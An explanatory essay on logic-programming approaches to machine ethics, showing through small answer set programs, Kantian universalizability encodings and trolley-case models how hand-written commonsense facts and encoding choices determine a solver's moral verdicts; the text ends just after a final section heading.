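# Hand-written commonsense knowledge and small test stories in logic-programming machine ethics

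## What does a logic-programming ethics system need to be told?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build computer systems that take moral considerations into account when they choose or judge actions. In one branch, researchers write moral principles as logic programs. A logic program is a list of facts and conditional rules, and separate software called a solver works out what follows from them. Given a principle and a description of a situation, the solver returns a verdict such as "permissible" or "impermissible". A reader can trace the verdict back line by line and see how much a person had to write for the solver to reach it.

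Much of this work comes from Paris and Lisbon. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist in Paris, began putting ethical theories into logic programs in the mid-2000s. His *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics* (2007) compared Aristotle, Kant and Benjamin Constant on a story about lying. In *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, published the same year, Pereira and Saptawijaya programmed the trolley cases, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley, but only if one other person dies. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia set out to build a more general system in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015), expanded it in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017), and turned to causality in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (2018).

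All of them chose a nonmonotonic logic. Unlike classical logic, it lets a new statement overturn an earlier conclusion. Ganascia starts from the common view that ethical rules are defaults, which hold in general but allow exceptions. Pereira and Saptawijaya likewise thought that negation in logic programming was well suited to handling exceptions in moral rules. Berreby and colleagues compare moral judgement with everyday inference. We conclude that a bird can fly, then drop the conclusion when we learn that it is a penguin, and our view of a theft can change in the same way as we learn the circumstances. The choice was also practical, because Ganascia could run his formalizations on existing solvers.

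### Facts, rules and answer sets

The Paris programs use answer set programming (ASP), in which the programmer states a problem as logical rules and a solver returns the consistent sets of conclusions that follow. Pereira and Saptawijaya used a closely related language. A five-line example about a library shows the main parts of ASP.

```
book(atlas).
book(novel).
reserved(atlas).
lendable(X) :- book(X), not reserved(X).
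:- not lendable(novel).
```

The first three lines are facts, true without conditions. `book`, `reserved` and `lendable` are predicates, the named properties a program uses to state facts. The fourth line is a rule. The sign `:-` means "if", so X is lendable if X is a book and `not reserved(X)` succeeds. The capital X stands for anything the program names. The last line is a constraint, a rule with nothing before the "if". It rejects any set of conclusions in which the novel is not lendable.

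The word `not` stands for negation as failure, so `not p` holds when the solver cannot derive `p`. No line states that the novel is free of reservations, but `not reserved(novel)` holds because the solver cannot derive `reserved(novel)`.

An answer set is one consistent set of conclusions. *Answer Set Programming* (Eiter, Ianni and Krennwallner, 2009) explains, with small examples, an exact test for whether a guessed set is an answer set. The test first replaces each variable in the rules with each named thing. It then deletes every rule that has `not p` among its conditions when p is in the guess, and removes the remaining `not` conditions, since the guess makes them true. If the conclusions that follow from the remaining rules are exactly the guess, the guess is an answer set.

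In the library example, suppose we guess the three facts plus `lendable(novel)`. We delete the atlas version of the rule because `reserved(atlas)` is in the guess, and we shorten the novel version to "the novel is lendable if it is a book". From the three facts and this shortened rule, we can derive exactly what we guessed, and the guess satisfies the constraint. No other guess passes both tests. If we add the fact `reserved(novel)`, we can no longer derive `lendable(novel)`. The constraint then rules out the only candidate, so the program has no answer set.

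A program can also have several answer sets. In an example from Eiter and colleagues, a man counts as single unless the solver can derive that he is a husband, and as a husband unless it can derive that he is single. Each assumption supports itself, so there are two answer sets. Someone then has to decide whether a conclusion counts when it appears in at least one answer set (brave reasoning) or only when it appears in all of them (cautious reasoning). That choice could matter a good deal for a moral verdict.

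*Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs* (Lierler, 2024) traces one interpretation of answer sets to the founding papers of the late 1980s. On this interpretation, an answer set is a set of beliefs that a rational agent could hold given the program, and the agent takes anything outside the set to be false. This assumption can be dangerous, as in an example that Eiter and colleagues take from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, in which an agent should cross a railway line if no train is approaching. If the rule is written with negation as failure, the agent crosses whenever it has no information about a train. Answer set programming has another negation, written with a minus sign, which requires proof that no train is approaching, so an agent without information stays where it is. By choosing between the two negations, the programmer decides what the agent does when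 it lacks information.

### Events and time

Moral stories involve actions with consequences, so a program needs to represent change. Most of the later Paris work uses the event calculus, a set of logical rules for how events make facts start or stop being true. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced it in 1986, and its early uses were in databases. A fact that can change over time, such as whether a door is open, is called a fluent. The version below reduces the rules that Berreby and colleagues published in 2017 to what one short story needs.

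```
holds(F,0)        :- initially(F).
initiates(E,F,T)  :- effect(E,F), occurs(E,T).
terminates(E,F,T) :- effect(E,neg(F)), occurs(E,T).
holds(F,T+1)      :- initiates(E,F,T).
clipped(F,T)      :- terminates(E,F,T).
holds(F,T+1)      :- holds(F,T), not clipped(F,T), time(T).
incomplete(E,T)   :- prec(F,E), not holds(F,T), time(T).
occurs(A,T)       :- performs(A,T), not incomplete(A,T).
occurs(E,T)       :- auto(E), not incomplete(E,T), time(T).
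causes(A,E)       :- occurs(A,T), effect(A,F), prec(F,E), occurs(E,T+1).
```

Here E is an event, F a fluent, T a moment and A an action. An event that occurs initiates a fluent if the fluent is one of its effects, and terminates it if the fluent's negation is one of its effects. The sixth line is the law of inertia, by which a fluent that holds now also holds at the next moment unless something terminates it. The full version makes an exception for fluents that lapse after a single moment, which the programmer has to mark. The seventh line covers preconditions. If an event needs a fluent and the solver cannot derive that the fluent holds, the event is incomplete and does not happen.

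Actions occur when someone performs them. The line with `auto` covers automatic events, which Berreby and colleagues present as their own addition to the calculus. These happen without an agent, as soon as all their preconditions hold. They let a program continue the story after the human act, and in most moral stories the harm occurs only then. The last line links an action to an event when the action brought about one of the event's preconditions. It covers a single link, while the published causal rules follow chains of any length.

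### Five kinds of material

Suppose a woman operates a sluice above her orchard. If she opens it, water fills a ditch and reaches the trees. Leaves have clogged the grate at the lower end of the ditch, so a full ditch will spill into a neighbour's cellar. May she open the sluice? The event rules above don't cover water or cellars, so a person has to add the following.

```
% domain axioms
effect(open_sluice, ditch_full).
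auto(flood).
prec(ditch_full, flood).
prec(grate_clogged, flood).
effect(flood, neg(cellar_dry)).

% scenario facts
time(0..1).
act(open_sluice).
performs(open_sluice, 0).
initially(cellar_dry).
initially(grate_clogged).

% value fact
good(cellar_dry).

% ethical rule
impermissible(A) :- act(A), causes(A,E), effect(E,neg(F)), good(F).
permissible(A)   :- act(A), not impermissible(A).
```

At moment 0 the cellar is dry, the grate is clogged and the keeper opens the sluice. There is no flood yet, because the ditch is not full. At moment 1 the ditch is full, and by inertia the grate is still clogged. Both preconditions of the flood now hold, so it occurs and the cellar stops being dry. The keeper's action caused an event that destroys something good, so the solver derives `impermissible(open_sluice)`.

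If the author leaves out `initially(grate_clogged)`, the solver cannot derive that the grate is clogged. The flood's preconditions are then not all met, so the action causes nothing bad and the last line yields `permissible(open_sluice)`. The solver does not report that a fact might be missing. Its output is the same whether the author checked the grate and found it clear or never thought about it.

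The 2017 framework of Berreby and colleagues has the same default as the sluice example, since every ethical theory in it ends with a line that permits whatever the program has not shown to be impermissible. Their rule for rights goes further. It counts an event that involves people as bad for a right if the program lists the loss of that right among the event's effects, and as good for it otherwise. If a programmer forgets to record a violation, the program therefore counts the event as good for the right it violates. A program could instead permit only what it can prove harmless, as the cautious railway rule does, but then someone must write down every fact the proof needs, including the state of the grate.

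The program has five kinds of material, which differ in how much a programmer can reuse in the next story. The generic axioms, which are the event rules, hold in every story. Berreby and colleagues describe their "event motor" as unique and unvarying, though they allow for different definitions of cause. The domain axioms concern one subject, so those about ditches would be useful in other stories about ditches but in few others. Someone has to write the scenario facts (who and what is present, which actions are possible, and how things stand at the start) afresh for each story.

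A value fact such as "a dry cellar is good" might apply to many stories, but the numbers and aims attached to values are less reusable. The 2017 framework weighs an event by multiplying the number of people it affects by a weight for their group and a weight for the value at stake, then subtracting the bad totals from the good. The programmer chooses both weights, as well as the aims of an action, which some of the theories require. Ganascia's earlier rule for choosing the least unjust action relies on a predicate `worse`, which ranks consequences. He takes the ranking as given because it depends on culture, surroundings or personal commitment.

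The last of the five parts, the ethical rule, states a moral principle and derives the verdict. It is designed to be reusable, and a programmer can swap one principle for another without changing the story. Recent work keeps this layered structure. *Human Emotion Verification by Action Languages via Answer Set Programming* (2026), which is about emotion rather than ethics, attaches interchangeable sets of constraints to one program and compares how events unfold under each set. *Formal Raising* (2026) gives each ethical property a priority level and a test that returns 1 if an action violates the property and 0 if not. Given these inputs, one can compare two actions mechanically by finding the highest priority level at which their counts of violations differ and preferring the action with the lower count at that level.

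### Two principles that the programs encode

Kant's universalizability test applies to maxims. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts: in these circumstances, do this act for this goal. The test forbids acting on a maxim that one could not will as a law for everyone without contradiction. In Ganascia's gloss, a person may adopt any set of rules that generalizes to all members of a society. The sluice keeper's maxim might be "when my trees are dry, I take water from the stream to save them". If every grower on the stream did so there might be plenty for all, or the stream might fail and defeat everyone's purpose. Which of these is the case depends on the stream, and a programmer would have to write it in. According to Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, the earlier proposals by Thomas Powers for computing Kant's test stayed abstract and had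 no implementation. (Dyoub and colleagues themselves favour adding inductive logic programming, which learns rules from labelled examples.)

The doctrine of double effect concerns actions with both a good and a bad effect. Berreby and colleagues list four conditions for permitting one: the act itself is good or indifferent, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, the agent intends only the good effect, and the good is at least equal to the bad. Saptawijaya and Pereira explain in *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics* that the doctrine depends on whether a harm is a side effect of reaching a good end or a means to it. The wet cellar is a side effect, since the trees would get their water even if the cellar stayed dry. So the keeper's case depends on whether the good is at least equal to the bad. If the programmer gives the orchard more weight than the cellar, the answer for the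 same afternoon changes to "permissible". This would also take a few new lines for a watering event, a mark that it is good, and the weights.

### Where the verdict comes from

Berreby and colleagues want the program, rather than its programmer, to do the moral reasoning, so they separate an "ethics-free" model of the world from the moral rules applied to it. The sluice program has the same structure. Its original verdict was "impermissible", but deleting a single line from any of the five kinds of material is enough to change the verdict to "permissible".

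| Material | Line deleted | Why nothing forbids the action now |
|---|---|---|
| Generic axioms | the law of inertia | the clog lapses after moment 0, so no flood occurs |
| Domain axioms | `effect(flood, neg(cellar_dry))` | the flood occurs but leaves the cellar dry |
| Scenario facts | `initially(grate_clogged)` | the flood lacks a precondition |
| Value facts | `good(cellar_dry)` | the cellar gets wet, but its dryness has no value |
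| Ethical rule | the line deriving `impermissible` | the program has no prohibition left |

Three of these lines contain no moral word, but the solver's verdict of "impermissible" depends on them as much as on the two that do. Removing `initially(cellar_dry)` does not change the verdict, because the ethical rule depends on what a flood does to dry cellars in general, not on whether this cellar was dry to begin with. The keeper would therefore be at fault even for flooding a cellar that was already under water, which someone who read only the English version of the principle, "do not cause the loss of something good", would hardly expect.

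## In programs for Kant's test, where does the contradiction come from?

Kant's universalizability test seems to offer a way to program ethics without value facts, because a forbidden maxim is supposed to produce a contradiction by itself. Ganascia turned to Kant for this reason. The first program in his 2007 paper ranked consequences with `worse`, but he left that ranking out of his Kantian program because he thought it rested on an implicit theory of value.

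Both programs cover the same story, in which a murderer asks the narrator where a friend is hiding. If the narrator tells the truth, the friend will die. The listing below keeps the Kantian program's structure but shortens its predicates. Lines 5 and 6 condense the requirement that the narrator answer.

```
maxim(P,S)  :- maxim(i,S), person(P).         % 1
maxim(i,truth) or -maxim(i,truth).            % 2
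maxim(i,lie) or -maxim(i,lie).                % 3
:- maxim(i,S), maxim(i,T), S != T.            % 4
answered    :- maxim(i,S).                    % 5
:- not answered.                              % 6
untrust(P)  :- maxim(P,lie).                  % 7
trust(P)    :- person(P), not untrust(P).     % 8
ideal_world :- trust(P).                      % 9
:- not ideal_world.                           % 10
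```

Line 1 universalizes the narrator's maxim, so everyone else adopts whatever maxim the narrator `i` adopts. Lines 2 and 3 let the solver give the narrator a maxim of truth-telling or of lying. Line 4 rules out having both, and lines 5 and 6 rule out having neither. Line 7 makes anyone with a maxim of lying untrustworthy, and line 8 makes everyone else trustworthy. Line 9 defines a world as ideal if it contains at least one trustworthy person, and line 10 rejects any world that is not ideal.

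Suppose the story has three people: the narrator, Peter and Paul. If the narrator adopts lying, line 1 gives Peter and Paul the same maxim, so nobody is trustworthy and line 10 rejects the result. If the narrator adopts truth-telling, all three are trustworthy. That leaves one answer set, in which the narrator tells the murderer where the friend is.

### What the solver adds

The solver reached the contradiction by combining two statements that Ganascia had written, not by finding one in the idea of universal lying: a person with a maxim of lying is untrustworthy, and a world with nobody to trust is unacceptable. The first is a domain axiom about how people respond to liars. The second is a value fact, although it takes the place of the discarded ranking of consequences.

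The universalization step in line 1 does affect the result. Without it, the narrator's lie would make only the narrator untrustworthy, Peter and Paul would keep the world ideal, and the solver would return one answer set for lying and another for telling the truth. But lines 1 to 6 treat truth and lies the same way, and only line 7 distinguishes them. If we replace `lie` with `truth` in line 7, the program forbids telling the truth by the same reasoning.

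Ganascia counts it as an advantage of Kant's principle that nobody has to write down preferences among actions. That is true of this program, but someone still had to write down a preference among societies. The preference is weak because line 9 requires only one trustworthy person, who can be the narrator. If Peter and Paul both had lying maxims of their own, an honest narrator's world would still count as "ideal", even though the narrator could trust nobody else. Elsewhere in the paper, Ganascia suggests a stricter criterion, that people may trust almost anyone, which would require a different line in the program.

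The rules in the conference text differ from the listing above in two places. First, the text gives line 9 as `ideal_world` if `not trust(P)` both times, although the surrounding prose requires at least one person whom one may trust. As printed, the rule makes a world ideal when somebody is untrustworthy, so a world of truth-tellers fails the constraint, a world of liars passes, and the narrator lies in the only answer set. Ganascia reports the opposite result and tested his programs on a solver, so the extra `not` is probably a misprint. Second, the text spells the maxim predicate one way in the copying rule and another way everywhere else. A solver would treat the two spellings as unrelated predicates and would never copy the narrator's maxim to anyone.

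The program has no measure of how often people lie and no predicate for whether a lie is discovered, though both seem relevant to trust. Having the maxim is enough to make a person untrustworthy, even if that person never acts on it. Ganascia writes that an undetected liar may mislead him and that he would withdraw his trust only from a liar he knew about, but line 7 withdraws it in both cases.

The program also contains no reason why trust matters. Wright (2019) argues in *The Duty of Veracity* that people cannot make choices in the robust way that a right to freedom requires unless they can rationally trust some sources of expert knowledge, and that a duty of truthfulness supports that trust. On this argument, the loss of trust is bad because it weakens people's ability to choose. A program that included this argument would need predicates for expertise, reliance and choice, and it might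 treat a lie to a murderer differently from a lie by a doctor.

Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, quotes part of a journal version of Ganascia's program. The quoted lines derive a lack of trust from lying but contain no constraint on an ideal world, so the reader has to supply the judgement that the loss of trust is intolerable. The copying rule also differs, because it gives the narrator's maxim to another person only if that person does not already have a different one. Adding the single fact that Peter tells the truth would therefore exempt him from the universal law, and he would stay trustworthy while the narrator lied.

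Wright objects that the program turns Kant's principle into a judgement about consequences, and that its answer sets only reflect choices the programmer made while encoding it. The first objection seems right. Kant's test is supposed to reject a maxim that defeats itself, as when a lie fails because nobody believes it any more. In this program the lie never fails, but it leads to a kind of society that line 10 excludes.

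### Ties between verdicts

The first program in the 2007 paper, based on Aristotle, shows what Ganascia hoped to avoid. It defines an action as unjust if its worst consequence is worse than that of some alternative. Ganascia wrote rules making lying worse than anything it is not known to be better than, and likewise for murder, so each could be ranked worse than the other. In half of the answer sets the narrator tells the truth, which leads to the murder, and in the other half the narrator lies. Both answers are conclusions under brave reasoning, but neither is under cautious reasoning.

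Ganascia then added one fact, that a lie is better than a murder, and every truthful answer set disappeared. He writes that no general principle supports such a preference and that the programmer has to state it without justification. In the journal lines that Wright quotes, the same preference is even shorter, just a condition in the rule on lying that makes an exception for murder.

His third program is based on Benjamin Constant's view that one owes the truth only to people who deserve it. In this program the narrator lies even without the added fact, because the preference is built into a rule. To decide whether someone deserves the truth, the solver checks whether the worst result of telling it is worse than a lie. No rule makes the reverse check, whether a lie is worse than a murder, so the tie cannot arise.

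A programmer can also accidentally create or remove a tie by the way they write an exception. Wright's *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines* works through a case from legal theory in which a minor has killed someone. One law requires punishing killers, and another forbids punishing minors. The natural first attempt looks like this.

```
killer.  minor.
punish  :- killer, not minor.
-punish :- minor, not killer.
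```

Each rule has an exception for the other, and both exceptions apply. The solver returns a single answer set containing the two facts it started with and no verdict. Wright tries three more versions, all reasonable translations of "unless", but they give different results.

| How the programmer writes the exceptions | What the solver returns |
|---|---|
| Punish killers unless they are minors; spare minors unless they are killers | the two input facts |
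| Punish killers unless the program derives that one should not, and the reverse for minors | two answer sets, one for each verdict |
| Apply each law unless a named exception to it holds, with no rule for deriving exceptions | no answer set |
| The same, with rules by which an exception holds when the law's conclusion cannot be derived | three answer sets, one of them without a verdict |

The third version fails because the solver cannot derive an exception, so both laws apply and their conclusions contradict each other. The fourth version is Wright's repair. A further constraint, that there must be a ruling, removes the answer set without a verdict. Each of the two remaining answer sets lists the exception it depends on, so that a court can choose between them. In a later example about a shooting in self-defence, adding a rule that exempts self-defence from the law against murder reduces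 the two answer sets to one. That rule is still hand-written, but Wright wants it to come from legitimate law rather than the programmer's own moral opinion.

The encoding alone can therefore cause a solver to reach no conclusion or find no answer set. In the minor's case, the facts and the two laws are the same in every encoding.

### A proof about lying and a proof about joking

Other researchers have tried to derive a contradiction closer to the one Kant had in mind. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) uses the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. The user writes definitions, assumptions and a statement to prove, and the software searches for a proof and checks it. Isabelle/HOL is not a logic-programming system and has no answer sets or negation as failure.

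Singh uses the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's interpretation of Kant's test, on which a maxim fails if it would no longer achieve its goal once everyone acted on it. In the definitions below, C, A and G are the circumstances, act and goal of a maxim M, s is a person, and a "world" is one way things could be.

```
s wills M             at every world, C → A(s)
M is effective for s  at every world, (s wills M) ↔ G
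M fails the test      at every world, if everyone wills M, M is not effective
M is well formed      at every world, ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A(s))
```

An axiom then prohibits every well-formed maxim that fails the test. To apply the test to lying, Singh defines a lie as knowingly uttering a falsehood with a goal that requires someone to believe it. She adds a "convention of trust": if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody believes it. Working by hand from these statements, we find that if everyone adopts the maxim, everyone utters the falsehood and nobody believes it. The goal therefore fails, and the maxim is not effective.

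A joke involves the same act as a lie and the same convention of trust, but its goal is amusement, which in Singh's definition does not require anyone to believe the falsehood. The joke is permissible and the lie prohibited because of one clause about what the speaker wants.

That English argument is a good one, but the printed computer proofs use a different one. Each proof lists the assumptions it uses, so any assumption missing from the list is not used in the proof.

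| Theorem | Assumptions the proof cites | Assumptions it leaves unused |
|---|---|---|
| Lying is prohibited | the maxim has three parts; it is well formed; the circumstances hold; Kant's test as an axiom | the definition of a lie; the convention of trust |
| Joking is permissible | the maxim has three parts; it is well formed; the definition of a joke | the convention of trust; the circumstances hold |
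| Lying to the murderer is permissible | the murderer's own maxim is well formed; the murderer is at the door | the narrator's maxim is well formed; three assumptions about belief |

The theorem about lying does not depend on what a lie is, apparently because of how "well formed" is defined. Singh wants to exclude empty maxims such as eating breakfast, when eating breakfast, in order to eat breakfast, so the circumstances (C) must not already contain the act or the goal (G). But in this logic `C → G` is false only where C is true and G is false. The formula therefore requires that, at every world, the circumstances hold, the goal is unmet, and the person does not perform the act.

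Nobody therefore wills a well-formed maxim, because willing it means performing the act whenever the circumstances hold. The statement "if everyone wills M, M is not effective" is then trivially true, because its first half is always false. Every well-formed maxim fails the test, and the axiom prohibits it, whether it concerns lying, joking or watering a garden. Singh's appendix includes a counterexample from a check that the axiom adds something to the underlying logic. It has the same pattern, with the circumstances true and the act and the goal false.

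The theorem about joking also assumes a well-formed maxim, so the axiom prohibits the joke too. Yet the theorem concludes that the joke is permissible. Both results can hold only if the assumptions about the joke are inconsistent, and a theorem prover can derive anything from inconsistent assumptions. The permission could not have come from the axiom, which states only when a maxim is prohibited.

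In a note beside the murderer proof, Singh explains that it does not use the commonsense assumptions because they are too weak to produce a prohibition on lying to a liar. That would be a sufficient explanation in the Paris answer set programs, which permit actions by default, but Singh's proof is in Isabelle, where failing to prove a prohibition does not prove a permission.

One way to repair the definition is to require only that the circumstances hold without the goal in at least one world. The argument about lying, worked out by hand, would then need both the definition of a lie and the convention of trust, as Singh intended. Permissions would need another axiom.

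### A single false promise

The most recent attempt, Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026), states the contradiction explicitly. It presents a logic meant for judging maxims without built-in moral intuitions, given enough nonmoral background knowledge. Unlike Singh's axiom, Olson's test works in both directions, so a maxim is permissible exactly when no contradiction follows from willing it along with its universal law.

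In his main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers falsely promising Jan that she will repay a loan. The universal law of her maxim is that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to someone. Olson adds three facts:

1. Someone other than Karli wants travel money.
2. A promise to repay brings in travel money only if the person who receives it believes it.
3. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

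In the proof, the first fact and the universal law imply that someone makes a false promise. The third fact then implies that nobody believes promises any more, and the second that Karli's promise cannot get her the money. So when she wills the universal law, she wills that her promise does not work. But she also wills that it does work when she acts on her maxim, because the logic assumes that a rational agent takes her act to be a means to her purpose. She cannot will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

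This comes much closer to Kant than a constraint on ideal worlds, since Karli's own purpose fails. But the third fact is extremely strong, because it makes one false promise by anyone destroy belief in all promises to repay. Karli's promise to Jan is false, so her maxim alone implies that nobody believes promises and hers will not work. It also implies that hers will work. The contradiction arises without the universal law or the first fact, so it does not depend on universalizing her maxim.

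The third fact can also make honest borrowing impermissible. Suppose we add to the background knowledge that a stranger once made a false promise to repay a loan. Then nobody believes promises, so an honest promise cannot bring in money either. Karli's maxim of borrowing honestly produces the same contradiction, and the logic forbids it. If we instead delete the third fact, the original contradiction disappears and her false promise becomes permissible.

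Olson acknowledges the underlying problem, which is that promising survives occasional breaches and the quantifiers "all" and "some" cannot express this. He plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". The practice of promising would then survive one false promise but not a world of false promisers, so the contradiction would depend on the universal law. Someone would still have to decide how many broken promises would end the practice.

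His other two examples have the same structure. Murdering a rival for a job is impermissible given the fact that the murderer keeps the job only if nobody murders him in turn. Never helping anyone is impermissible given the fact that every rational agent needs someone else's help to stay alive. These facts contain no moral words and seem more secure than the one about promises, but they are still the logic's only source of information about which acts defeat their own purpose.

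### Are the facts few and uncontroversial?

Singh defends this reliance on background facts. She writes that her examples need only "few, uncontroversial common sense facts", and that most philosophers do not bother to justify the idea that universal lying destroys belief, because it is so widely accepted. She is right about the number, since Olson uses only three facts and the program at the start of this section has one line about how lying affects trust.

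Almost everyone would also accept that lying damages trust, but a program needs a more exact statement. The three systems encode the claim in three ways that are not equivalent.

| System | What has to happen | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ganascia | one person has a maxim of lying | trust in that person |
| Singh | everyone utters the same falsehood | belief in that falsehood |
| Olson | one person makes one false promise | belief in every promise to repay |

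Singh's version is the easiest to accept because it is the weakest. Nothing follows from it if even one person refrains from the lie. Olson's version is false in any society where people still lend money after someone has cheated a lender. The versions make different assumptions about how trust works, and agreeing with the English sentence doesn't determine which is right.

The definition of lying is also disputed. The verdict on jokes depends on treating a lie as an attempt to make someone believe a falsehood. Bacin (2022), in *Lying, Deception, and Dishonesty*, argues that deception is not the defining feature of lying in Kant's account, which allows for lies that do not aim to deceive. A programmer who followed Bacin would have to replace the clause that separates lies from jokes, though the new definition might still permit jokes.

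The murderer example depends on even more specific facts. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* gives Korsgaard's assumption that the murderer thinks you do not know his plan, although you do. A lie to him can then succeed even if everyone lies to murderers, because he does not expect to be treated as one. Singh also assumes that if a maxim is universal, people believe that others act on it, which she calls her heaviest assumption. This connects what people do with what others know about it, a connection the 2007 program lacks.

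As Singh notes, Korsgaard accepts that the argument does not cover a murderer who announces his intentions. She thinks one should refuse to answer him. So changing what one character believes about another is enough to change the moral conclusion. But the printed proof uses none of the assumptions about belief, so it would give the same permission whatever the murderer believed.

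## Which hand-written facts decide the trolley case?

Under the doctrine of double effect, a trolley case depends on whether a death is a means or a side effect. A programmer can write down which it is, or give the solver enough facts about trains to work it out. Pereira and Saptawijaya programmed six trolley cases in 2007. In Bystander, a man can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. In Footbridge, he can shove a heavy man off a bridge so that the man's body stops the trolley. The doctrine permits throwing the switch but not shoving the man. The central rules follow, in the notation used so far.

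```
% Bystander
kill(1)                   :- turn_side, on_side(X), human(X).
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) :- turn_side, kill(N).

% Footbridge
kill(1)                   :- human(X), on_track(X).
end(save_men, i_kill(N))  :- human(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).
end(save_men, ni_kill(N)) :- inanimate_object(X), stop_train(X), kill(N).

% double effect
intentional_killing :- end(save_men, i_kill(N)).
:- intentional_killing.
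```

`i_kill` marks a killing as intentional and `ni_kill` marks it as unintentional. The last line rejects any option that involves an intentional killing. The program then compares the remaining options by the number of deaths, so it chooses throwing the switch over watching five people die. In Footbridge, the rule against intentional killing leaves watching as the only option.

Berreby and colleagues objected in 2015 that this builds the answer into the program. They argue that "a human stops the train and someone dies" does not show that the killing was intentional, so the programmer has done the moral reasoning and the solver only looks up the result. They add that each new case needs a new program, even when the cases have much in common.

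The objection is right about Bystander, where the rule attaches `ni_kill` to turning the trolley. It is less fair to the other five cases, which Pereira and Saptawijaya printed in full in a 2009 journal version. Those five share the pair of rules shown under Footbridge, which classify a killing as intentional if the thing that stops or slows the trolley is human. In one case, a man stands in front of a heavy rock on the side track. The rock slows the trolley, so the rules classify his death as unintentional without a separate label for it. The rules are a crude test of whether a death is a means, and they never check that the person who stops the trolley is the one who dies.

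The journal version also has an example that fits the objection better. It adds the philosopher Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which permits an act done because a harm will occur but not one done in order that it occur. In the story, a side track loops back towards the five, and a man either already stands on it or has to be shoved there. In the program, these two endings are `standing_hitting` and `placing_hitting`, and the "principle" just defines an intentional killing as `placing_hitting`, the name of one ending in this one story.

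The complaint about new programs is also correct. If we delete the man from the side track in Bystander, throwing the switch would harm nobody. But the program's only ending for throwing the switch requires a killing, and another constraint rejects any option without an ending, so the program rules out throwing it and the five die. Adding a line that records zero deaths on an empty track would fix this.

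### A test in place of the label

There seems to be no direct reply to the objection. Saptawijaya and Pereira, in *Logic Programming for Modeling Morality*, acknowledge that they modelled each case individually and that the definition of intentional killing depends on the rules of the case. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, do not cite the 2015 paper, but they replace the label with a test, which counts the harm as a means if the goal would have failed without it. Here are their rules for the looped track, with the names lengthened.

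```
saved         :- hit.
hit           :- train_on_side, man_on_side.
train_on_side :- divert.
man_on_side.
```

To apply the test, the program suppresses only `hit`. It can then no longer derive `saved`, so the man's death is a means and diverting the trolley is impermissible. The same test distinguishes terror bombing from tactical bombing. In the terror bombing program, the war ends because civilian deaths terrify the enemy, whereas in the tactical bombing program it ends because a military target is gone, and would have ended without the civilian deaths.

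This answers part of the objection, since nobody labels the killing any more. But the result still depends on the hand-written rule `saved :- hit`. If that rule were `saved :- train_on_side`, the test would count the same death as a side effect.

In a 2018 paper, Berreby and colleagues repeated their objection that other systems encode causal relations that they should infer, again citing the 2007 program. Elsewhere in the paper, they list Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, a longer account of the new test, among analyses of causality, but they do not discuss whether it answers their objection.

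### The world model of 2015

Their own remedy is the "ethics-free" world model with its separate moral rules. The model has a main track and a side track, each divided into numbered sections. Group 1 is the five workmen, group 2 is one person walking on the side track, and group 3 is the onlooker on the bridge. The same story includes both possible actions, throwing the switch and pushing the onlooker. The listing gives the main facts, with the spelling made consistent.

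```
% who is where
initially(alive(G)).
initially(on(train, main(0))).
initially(on(group1, main(4))).    nb_persons(group1, 5).
initially(on(group2, side(3))).    nb_persons(group2, 1).
initially(on(group3, bridge)).     nb_persons(group3, 1).

% actions
effect(push(G,B), on(G,B)).
effect(switch, neg(on(train, main(0)))).
effect(switch, on(train, side(0))).

% the moving train
prec(on(train,B), run(train,B)).
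effect(run(train, side(N)), on(train, side(N+1))).
effect(run(train, main(N)), on(train, main(N+1))).

% collisions
prec(on(train,B), crash(G,B)).
prec(on(G,B), crash(G,B)).
effect(crash(G,B), neg(alive(G))).
effect(crash(G,B), neg(on(train,B))).
priority(crash(G,B), run(train,B)).
```

The train's position lasts only one moment, so the train has to keep running to have a position. The last line means that when a collision and a run are both possible on the same section, only the collision happens.

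The moral layer counts an event as undesirable if it ends a right. The paper does not list the rights, but being alive is the only obvious candidate among the story's fluents. The push depends on the following rule.

```
impermissible(A,T) :- occurs(A,T), undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2),
                      consequence(A,E1), prevents(E1,E2).
```

In words, an action is impermissible if it causes one bad event that prevents another bad event. Event A prevents event B if A ends something that B depends on, directly or through a chain, while B's other preconditions hold, and B never happens.

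We can now derive the verdict on the push.

1. At moment 0 the agent pushes the onlooker onto section 2 of the main track, and the train runs from section 0 to section 1.
2. At moment 1 the train runs on to section 2.
3. At moment 2 the train and the onlooker are both on section 2. The collision has priority, so the onlooker dies and the train goes no further.
4. The push put the onlooker on section 2, which was a precondition of the collision. The collision is therefore a consequence of the push.
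5. The collision took the train off section 2. From there it would have run to sections 3 and 4 and hit the workmen, who are still on section 4. That second collision never happens, so the first one prevents it.
6. Both collisions end a life or would have ended one, so both are undesirable. The rule applies, and the push is impermissible.

Throwing the switch also leads to a death, when the train hits the walker on section 3 of the side track. But that collision only takes the train off the side track, which doesn't lead to the workmen. The switch itself saves them, and throwing it violates no right, so the rule doesn't apply and the program permits throwing the switch.

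No line in the program labels either death as a means or a side effect, so the solver has derived the difference. Its method also seems better than the counterfactual test in one respect. Suppose a boulder on section 3 would have stopped the train anyway, and the agent still pushes the onlooker. The workmen would have lived without his death, so the counterfactual test counts it as a side effect and permits a pointless killing. The 2015 rules follow the chain of track sections without accounting for the boulder, so they still count his death as preventing the workmen's and forbid the push. Berreby and colleagues rejected a simple counterfactual definition of cause because of backup causes like this, but their program reaches a sensible verdict here by treating his death as preventing a collision that the boulder would have prevented anyway.

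### Changing one fact at a time

The results in this part were derived by hand from the published rules, without running a solver, except for the result of reversing the group sizes, which Berreby and colleagues report.

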